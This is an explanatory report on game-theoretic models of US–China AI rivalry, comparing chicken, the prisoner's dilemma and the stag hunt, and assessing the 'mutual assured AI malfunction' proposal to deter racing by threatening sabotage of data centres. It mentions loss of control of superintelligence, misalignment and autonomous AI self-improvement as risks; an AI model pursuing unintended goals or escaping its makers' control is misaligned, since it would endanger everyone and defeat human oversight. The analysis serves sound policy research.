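# Chicken, brinkmanship and mutual sabotage as models of great-power AI rivalry

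## The game of chicken and the vocabulary of threats

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to give way, but both would rather give way than collide. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Political scientists use the game as a model of nuclear crises. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because two great powers competing to lead in the most advanced systems might be heading for a collision that neither wants. Under a 2025 proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), such rivals would hold each other back by standing ready to sabotage any bid for dominance. Judging whether that could work requires some game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a few terms for kinds of threat that are easy to confuse.

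### Three games compared

A game is chicken if each player ranks the four possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst: standing firm while the other yields, both yielding, yielding alone, and both standing firm (the crash). Other rankings define other games, two of which come up often in writing about arms races.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) describes the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep silent, both get light sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. Talking is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both talk, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters surround a stag. A hunter who leaves to chase a passing rabbit gets a small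 meal, but the stag escapes. No hunter gains by leaving if the others stay, but each may leave if he suspects that another will leave first.

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and the equilibrium is "pure" if each side picks one action with certainty. In the comparison of the three games below, "hold back" means swerving in chicken, keeping silent in the prisoner's dilemma, or waiting for the stag in the stag hunt, and "press on" means the opposite.

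| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Press on alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both press on | One side presses on, the other holds back (two versions) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Press on alone | Both hold back | Both press on | Hold back alone | Both press on |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back | Press on alone | Both press on | Hold back alone | Both hold back; both press on |

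Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how players rank the two worst outcomes. The worst outcome in chicken is that neither side yields, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is yielding alone. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, sorts the games by two motives: the temptation to exploit a rival's restraint, and a fear of being exploited strong enough that a side would rather fight. Players in the prisoner's dilemma have both motives, those in the stag hunt have only the fear, and those in chicken have only the temptation. So a player in chicken who is sure that the other will stand firm yields, however unwillingly, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma never yields.

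Perhaps none of the three games fits. Oye relays a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts use these games too readily. When two states are in conflict, analysts should first suspect what Oye calls Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers an arms race to joint restraint and the two sides therefore share no interest in cooperating.

Chicken has two pure equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. In one, player A stands firm and B yields, which is A's best outcome and B's third-best; in the other, the roles are reversed. The glossary entry *Game of Chicken* notes that both are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one player without hurting the other. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that one player will yield, but it doesn't predict which one. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the winner is the driver who convinces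 the other, through bluster or reputation, that he or she is more willing to risk the crash.

### A worked example

Numbers help show how two players who both dread a crash can still end up in one. Suppose each player gets 1 for winning, 0 if both yield, −1 for yielding alone and −10 for a crash. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
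| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Besides its two pure equilibria, the game has a "mixed" one, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose B stands firm with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is −10*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 − 11*q*, from standing firm and −1*q* + 0(1 − *q*), or −*q*, from yielding. These are equal when *q* is 0.1, so only then is A willing to choose at random. A does better to stand firm if *q* is lower and to yield if it is higher. The same reasoning applies to B, so in the mixed equilibrium each side stands firm with probability 0.1. They crash 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), both yield 81% of the time, and one side wins outright in the remaining 18%.

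If the crash is ten times worse, at −100, A is indifferent when 1 − 101*q* equals −*q*, so *q* falls to 0.01 and the probability of a crash to 0.0001. The crash is now a hundred times less likely, so the expected loss from crashes (probability times harm) drops from 0.1 to 0.01. This arithmetic underlies the idea that more terrible weapons make the world safer.

This result is fragile, partly because the calculation leaves out accidents. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cars collide whatever the drivers decide, the expected loss from crashes is about 0.11 in both versions of the game, so accidents cancel the whole benefit of making the crash more terrifying. The calculation also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas the pure equilibria depend only on their order, and nobody can say whether a war over AI would be a −10 or a −100. Slantchev, who works the same example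 with a crash at −5 and gets a 4% chance of war, tells students not to treat such figures as general probabilities.

Stranger still, each side's probability of standing firm in the mixed equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs, not its own. Powell's *Some introductory notes on game theory* gives the general formula. If the other side's payoffs are *w* for winning, *c* for the compromise when both yield, *s* for submitting alone and *d* for disaster, a side stands firm with probability (*w* − *c*) / [(*w* − *c*) + (*s* − *d*)]. Suppose that A comes to value a win at 2 instead of 1, with the crash still at −10. A's own probability of standing firm stays at 0.1, but B's rises to about 0.18, because B must now be more likely to stand firm to keep A indifferent between standing firm and yielding. It is hard to picture a government behaving like this, and Powell, who uses mixed equilibria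 throughout a book on nuclear deterrence, concedes that it is far from clear what they correspond to in the world.

When neither player in a game of chicken can see in advance what the other will do, there is some risk of a crash, even if both are rational and know that a crash is the worst outcome for each of them. Slantchev's lesson for historians is that a war plainly against both sides' interests does not prove that either leadership was stupid or evil, because each may have taken a gamble that was reasonable at the time. He also recalls a radio interview in which a Greenpeace official said that activists in small boats would stop a large ship and ran no risk because the captain was bound to turn away. Slantchev calls this nonsense, because the captain would have no reason to turn if nobody were in danger of drowning.

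### From reckless drivers to nuclear strategy

The word "brinkmanship" is slightly older than the comparison with the game of chicken. In the mid-1950s John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, described in *Life* magazine a policy of going "to the brink", and the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson turned the phrase into a noun, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) recounts. In 1959 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the policy to a sport of "youthful degenerates" who drive fast cars at each other along a white line. He used the comparison to attack the governments on both sides, which were risking hundreds of millions of lives besides their own. He predicted that losing face would eventually seem worse than annihilation, and neither side would swerve.

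Within a few years, strategists were using the image without the scorn. Herman Kahn, an American analyst of nuclear war, published *On Escalation* in 1965. Rosenblatt (1965), in *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, likened the book's metaphors and models to smoked glass, through which a reader could look at something otherwise unbearable. A less friendly reviewer, in The New York Review of Books, called it a primer in arm-twisting. Kahn defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which the reviewer thought resembled the teenagers' game.

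The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its most lasting form, a theory of how rivals compete by raising a risk that they share. Schelling's examples often involve collision courses, as in chicken, but Amadae, a historian of game theory, writes that he defended mutual assured destruction, the condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, by modelling the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma. People disputed which game fitted the nuclear case long before anyone asked the same question about AI.

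### Deterrence, compellence and attacking first

Deterrence is preventing an action by means of a threat. Deterrence by punishment uses a threat to hurt the rival afterwards, by enough to outweigh the gain from the action. A city relies on it when it could not stop an invader but could make the conquest ruinous. Deterrence by denial uses a threat to make the action fail, as when a city's walls are too high to climb. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, draws much the same line between resistance that makes an attack too painful and defence that simply blocks it. One act can do both. A threat to wreck a rival's data centre is denial to the extent that the damage would stop the project, and punishment to the extent that it would only make the project more expensive.

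Compellence is Schelling's word for a threat meant to make a rival do something or undo something it has done. In one of his examples, A parks across the road and need do nothing more, because B must then decide whether to hit A. If B wants A to move, B has to drive at A fast enough that only A can prevent the collision, which is harder to arrange and harder to believe. Compellence needs a deadline, because without one the rival can keep putting off compliance. It also needs a clear demand, since "go back" doesn't specify how far. Finally, it needs a believable promise that the pressure will end once the rival complies, because otherwise the rival has no reason to comply.

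Schelling observes that a threat to stop something a rival is already doing has some of the character of compellence, even if the side making the threat calls it deterrence. This matters a great deal for AI because companies are already training their most advanced models. Telling a rival to halt that work is close to compellence, and is more difficult than deterring it from ever taking a clearly marked future step.

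Threats of either kind have to be credible, and Powell uses a small game to show that a threat can support an equilibrium even when it is not credible. The Soviet Union decides whether to challenge the United States. If it does, the United States can launch an all-out nuclear attack, which leaves each side with −10, or submit, which leaves the United States with −8. If the Soviet leaders expect an attack and so make no challenge, the result is an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing its plan alone. But if the challenge did come, the United States would submit, because −8 is better than −10. Game theorists rule out such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means that every threatened move must be the best one available when the time comes to carry it out.

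A pre-emptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes to be imminent, while a preventive attack comes much earlier and aims to keep a rival from gaining a dangerous capability at all. Fear of pre-emption is self-reinforcing because, as Schelling points out, an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to attack at once. A threat therefore deters only if it also assures the enemy that it won't be attacked if it holds back. Such reassurance does less to avert a preventive attack, because the attacker expects to lose its chance to stop the rival whatever the rival intends today.

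Russell, who later criticized brinkmanship, is the usual example of someone tempted by preventive war. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, he wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for such a war outright from calling for it only if the Soviets refused certain terms, such as international control of atomic energy, and places Russell in the second group. Russell hoped that the threat would be enough. In the vocabulary above, this is compellence backed by the threat of preventive war.

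### What a frontier AI project is

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a model at least as good as the best in existence. It needs specialised chips in very large numbers, and data centres to house, power and cool them. It also needs researchers and engineers, whose knowledge of what works is often unwritten. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Because the weights are a computer file, a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, though running it still takes chips. A developer who keeps a copy elsewhere still has the model if a building burns down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, compares chips to uranium, as the scarce input that governments can count and control, and points out that much of chip production depends on Taiwan.

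Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state might fear a rival's AI project. The rival might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and keep control of it. Or the rival might build it in haste and lose control, which would endanger everyone. They distinguish two degrees of advantage that a state could gain if it kept control. It might gain weapons that let it subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by neutralising its rivals' nuclear forces, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that works. A state might also fear for its economy, because a country's output may come to depend on how many chips it has if AI agents can do the work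 of skilled staff.

The military examples are conjectures about technology that does not yet exist. But states can fear a capability before it is proven. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had an arsenal. A rival can also cause fear without meaning any harm. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes the general problem that steps which make one state safer tend to make others less safe. A government that funds AI only to avoid falling behind looks, from abroad, much like one that is trying to get ahead.

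At the end of 2026, private companies, not ministries, run the leading AI projects. The strongest models available to the public come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind them, but make the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

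## When an AI race is chicken and when it is a prisoner's dilemma

The usual case for racing to build advanced AI treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. A country that holds back will lose if its rival races, and a country that races will win if its rival holds back, so each country should race whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a central tenet of the pro-racing view and dispute it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.) Whether the reasoning holds depends partly on how dangerous racing is and on how much danger a second racer adds once the first has started. The second question gets less attention.

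### The RAND race model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models the race as a single choice made by each of two countries. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has picked. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI first, so "holding back" here means proceeding carefully rather than stopping.

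The first mover gets a payoff of *A*. The second mover gets *B*, a smaller but still positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology too. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one races, the slower side's chance falls to *x*, less than a half. If either country races, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers.

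| Choices | Expected payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Both hold back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* |
| It holds back alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Both race | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Comparing the first two rows shows that a country facing a restrained rival gains by racing if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*. This product, *G*, is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the extra value of coming first instead of second. When *G* exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. When *c* exceeds *G*, it is a coordination game with the payoffs of a stag hunt.

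In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile they earn returns on the AI they already have. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when it earns a country at least (*G* − *c*)(1 − *p*)/*p* more per round than racing alone would, where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in that round. If *G* − *c* is 11, the required margin is about 1.2 when *p* is 0.9 and 11 when *p* is 0.5. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far off. The outlook may be worse once a race is under way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that the prospect of a catastrophe both sides would share does not affect the decision to deploy.

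### How chicken can arise

In chicken, a country that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back, but in the RAND model it always does better to race too. Once the rival is racing, the country incurs the loss *c* whatever it does, so joining the race raises its payoff by *G*.

According to an appendix to the RAND report, chicken requires unrealistic assumptions. The slower side would have to be more likely to win, and either second place would have to be worth more than first or the cost of racing would have to be negative. Of those last two conditions, only a negative cost can produce chicken under the model's own payoffs, because if the slower side is favoured and second place is worth more, the two reversals cancel out and *G* is positive again.

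So chicken is missing because the model assumes that a single racer causes as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that relaxing it would change the game, but they don't work out how. The extension that follows is original to this report.

Let *c*₁ be the shared harm if one side races, *c*₂ the shared harm if both do, and *M* the average of *A* and *B*. A country then gets *M* + *G* − *c*₁ from racing alone, *M* if both hold back, *M* − *G* − *c*₁ from holding back alone, and *M* − *c*₂ if both race. If its rival holds back, the country does better by racing when *G* exceeds *c*₁. If its rival races, it does better by racing only when *G* exceeds *c*₂ − *c*₁, the harm that a second racer adds. The game is chicken when racing is the better response to a restrained rival but not to a racing one, which requires *G* > *c*₁ and *c*₂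 > *G* + *c*₁.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Then *G* is 0.2 × 80, or 16, and *M* is 60. Changing only the two costs can produce all three games.

| *c*₁, *c*₂ | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 71 | 60 | 39 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 40 | 71 | 60 | 39 | 20 | Chicken |
| 30, 35 | 46 | 60 | 14 | 25 | Stag hunt |

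The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ here only in what happens if both sides race. Racing alone is fairly safe in either game, but if both race, the result in chicken is disastrous. A fourth possibility, which game theorists call Harmony, arises with losses of 30 and 60, when a country does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. For the sake of argument, they accept two premises that they attribute to people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then try to show that these premises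 make racing a bad idea.

A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack it or steal its results. A system able to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. That loss would be more likely because such a large advantage implies progress so fast that methods of control might not keep up. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, which would threaten the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend. In the notation above, their claim is roughly that *c*₁ exceeds *G*, so even racing alone is not worth it.

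They conclude from this that an agreement would not need perfect verification, since a state would have no reason to cheat unless it thought its rival was cheating. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the printed table swaps these two payoffs, which doesn't fit the argument in the text). With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, or about 11%. With the stag-hunt numbers in the table above, the chance has to be over 44%.

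In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, restraint is much harder to justify. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% risk that China will build it if America does not, which it considers equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint, because a state so close to finishing can remove the threat from its rival by building first. Verification that is good enough years before superintelligence may be inadequate when a state is about to build it.

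A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar case with simpler payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains *W* and the other loses *W*. If the side that builds it loses control, both sides lose *D*. Racing alone then beats joint restraint only if the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

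How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect that dividing line, but it matters a great deal in the RAND model. The models differ because joint restraint in the forum post means that nobody builds the technology. In the RAND model somebody always builds it, so even if both countries hold back, each has an even chance of coming second. A state that dreads coming second therefore has much more reason to accept an agreement to stop than an agreement to go slowly.

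Some heads of AI companies express stag-hunt preferences. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A government might rank the outcomes differently than these company heads do.

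### Whether a second racer adds danger

Chicken requires a large gap between *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the risk of losing control doesn't seem to create one by itself. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, but say the model may also apply to states. Disaster strikes when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold. The risk depends only on the leader's level, so a rival just behind adds no danger directly. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops, as in the stag hunt.

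In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced and at zero if the winner paused to maximise safety. A second racer therefore adds some danger, because with only one racer the careful side sometimes wins. For evenly matched states, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, their formulas imply a risk of about 12% with one racer and 15% with two. That gap is too small to make the game chicken, and their formulas never produce chicken as long as catastrophe counts as a loss at all.

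War is a more likely source of the extra danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and would aggravate the dispute over Taiwan. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Two states might then go to war, each expecting to win. These risks plausibly grow when both sides race.

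But Katzke and Futerman give a reason to think that a lone racer is more provocative than two racers. A rival that expects to lose has a strong motive to attack, while one that thinks it might win can wait. If this is right, much of the risk of war belongs in *c*₁, and the game becomes less like chicken and more like a stag hunt.

Haste could also widen the gap, because two racers might push each other to cut more corners than either would cut alone. The RAND model leaves this out because it has only one accelerated pace. Roussel and colleagues also concede that a state that lost the race might later build its own system, which would change the odds of losing control. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities. The models do suggest that an AI race resembles chicken only if the worst danger comes from the clash between two racers. If that danger comes from the technology itself,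 the race is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

### What turns on the answer

If a state is sure its rival will race, it should hold back in chicken, where its payoff in the example is 39 for holding back and 20 for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma it should race too, because its payoff is then 50 instead of 39. It should also race in the stag hunt, for a payoff of 25 instead of 14.

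Governments are rarely sure whether a rival will race, and their best choice can depend on how likely they think it is. In the chicken example, a state should race if it puts the chance below about 37% and hold back if it puts it higher. In the stag-hunt example, it should hold back if the chance is below 56% and race if it is higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance does not affect the best choice.

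A conspicuous national effort to win might therefore scare off a rival that sees the game as chicken, but it would draw a rival that sees a stag hunt into the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is true of China, either the game is not chicken or the Chinese leadership doesn't think it is.

Agreements also work differently across these games. In a stag hunt, each side needs only to be confident that the other is complying. In the chicken and prisoner's dilemma examples, a side whose rival complies gets 71 by cheating and 60 by complying, so verification has to come with a penalty. A penalty of more than 11 that fell only on a lone racer would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the chicken example, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

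### Sabotage as an equilibrium

One way to penalise a racer is to damage its project. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games, beginning with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each side chooses to sabotage the other.

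Root then adds the possibilities that AGI might lead to "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, that the two sides might face each other repeatedly, and that either might strike pre-emptively. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The result for repetition is surprising, because repeated play is the textbook way to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues find that it can sustain restraint. Root finds conditions for cooperation only in the last extension, where existential and systemic risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation build up over time. The two sides would then cooperate by supporting nonproliferation.

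Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which sabotage is the uncooperative move, so each side does better by sabotaging, no matter what the other does. This is a problem for the MAIM proposal, which relies on a threat of sabotage that neither side should have to carry out. A country that holds back will be sabotaged anyway, so the threat gives it no reason to hold back. For the threat to deter, each side must prefer to leave a restrained rival alone, perhaps because sabotage is expensive or invites retaliation.

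### When each side believes it is in a different game

So far we have assumed that both governments see the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Roussel and colleagues, and both teams leave differing beliefs to future work. The three sets of numbers above give an idea of how differing beliefs could affect the race. Suppose first that each government knows how the other sees the payoffs.

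| One side sees | The other side sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | The side that sees chicken holds back; its rival races |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both race |
| Chicken | Stag hunt | No stable pair of choices |

If one government has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of chicken, the government that worries less about a joint race gets its way, even if it is wrong about the danger. If the other government has the payoffs of a stag hunt instead, it is the more cautious of the two and races only because it knows that its rival will.

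In the last pairing, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If both sides hold back, the side that sees chicken is tempted to race. Its rival then races too, to avoid being left behind. The side that sees chicken then backs off, its rival is happy to do the same, and the cycle starts again. The only equilibrium is mixed: the side that sees chicken races 56% of the time and its rival 37%, so both race at once about a fifth of the time. Real governments don't choose at random, but they might well alternate between racing and holding back.

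The problem is worse if the governments also misread each other. A state that sees the race as chicken, and wrongly thinks its rival does too, may race because it expects the rival to give way. Both then race, which is the worst outcome for the first state. Its rival finds this outcome disappointing but tolerable and sees no reason to stop.

Some evidence suggests that American beliefs about an AI race do not match China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues describe a belief in the United States that a race is already under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in 2026 President Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building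 the most advanced models. If so, an American government that assumes a prisoner's dilemma could push China into racing. But Chinese intentions are hard to observe and could change quickly.

Two states can also behave differently because one is ahead, even if they agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues find a region they call Subversion, where the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace. Under their formulas, at the lower level of uncertainty, these states fall in the region if catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The front-runner's lead lets it be careful, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. The result looks like chicken because one side yields, but which side yields depends on who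 is ahead rather than on nerve.

Suspicion alone can cause a race, even when each side would stop if the other did. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each side thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A rational rival convinced that it is in a prisoner's dilemma would also never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational rivals are very unlikely to race forever.

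Detecting quickly whether a rival has stopped does not always help. When detection takes time, each side would like to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and the race becomes a waiting game much like chicken. Faster detection reduces what each side loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, it can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both sides stop at once, which returns only when detection becomes faster still.

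## The proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage

With the payoffs worked out above, a penalty on whoever races alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for such a penalty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will not bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

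### Why a rival would step in

A state is in danger whether its rival keeps control of superintelligence or loses it, so the state can decide that the rival's project has to stop without working out which outcome is more likely.

The route that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues is "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing world-class research around the clock at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state running the process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that some states might run it anyway. Officials who saw defeat by a rival as no better than extinction might accept a risk of 10% or more. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable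 chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither a voluntary moratorium nor an American crash programme offers an easier solution. They think a moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. They also argue that a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would be easy to see from space, and that China would act against it before finding out whether it worked.

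### The ladder, and the trouble with hardening

The proposal's escalation ladder starts with spying and rises to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then to physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. The proposal describes physical attacks as "likely unnecessary". It puts the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, but theft helps the thief catch up rather than slowing the victim down, so the thief has less reason to escalate further.

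Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening a state's project against attack would take too long and cost too much. Nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be difficult, and expanding the site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Even then, insiders and hackers could reach the project, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

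*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that MAIM is the default and needs no treaty, only a shared recognition of the situation. But its wording varies on whether MAIM already exists. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers; in the summary, the world is "already approaching" it; in an appendix, it "may soon exist". The difference matters because deterrence requires more than vulnerable data centres. Leaders must also expect sabotage and hold back because of it.

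There is little sign of that so far. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Companies on both sides are openly pursuing what MAIM is supposed to deter, perhaps because they don't think any government is close to acting. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption", which their measures would turn into something steadier. This claim is more modest than the original one and easier to believe.

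### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. Each side should make its escalation ladder clear, so the other doesn't mistake a limited act for the start of something larger. States should build up their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so they don't have to resort to missiles, and should put large data centres far from cities in case someone does. They should also stop chips from being smuggled to extremists and rogue regimes, because the scheme works only among governments that respond rationally to threats.

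Under the proposal, the great powers would also agree not to fortify data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival. The agreement would be modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

Inspection, the cooperative counterpart of spying, would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. AI systems might inspect code on site and report only whether the project kept to the rules, which would protect trade and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. As a cooperative counterpart to sabotage, they also suggest joint off-switches, with which states could halt a project together.

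These measures require a state to leave its most valuable project open to its most capable enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend enough security to keep model weights from well-financed terrorists, but not the higher level needed to keep out the best state hackers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that growing wealth from AI will ease relations between the great powers, which could then run a slow recursion (AI autonomously developing better AI) under joint supervision, accept very little risk and share the benefits.

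### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM threatens to make an AI project fail before it is finished, whereas mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine its name resembles, threatens a state with ruin after it attacks. In deterrence theory, the nuclear threat is punishment and the threat of sabotage is mainly denial. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and they compare it to American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

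They argue that some familiar requirements of nuclear deterrence therefore don't apply. A state doesn't need a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is supposed to deter by itself. The scheme could still be of some use if deterrence fails, since a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

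Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption" because they think states would see a rival's superintelligence project as an imminent threat to their existence. But much of it would be preventive in the usual sense, because it would come well before any assault. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not.

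The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also awkward because data centres play two roles in it. Nuclear stability depends on cities being exposed and missiles being safe. Hendrycks and colleagues liken data centres to missile silos when they recommend remote sites, but their advice against fortification treats data centres like the cities, which have to stay vulnerable.

### Three premises and their odds

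Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers the clearest reconstruction of the argument. For simplicity, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His three premises are:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything comparable.
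2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development to avoid that fate.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

He gives the premises probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about 25%. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so they can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
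|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not carry out effective sabotage | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China sabotages, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
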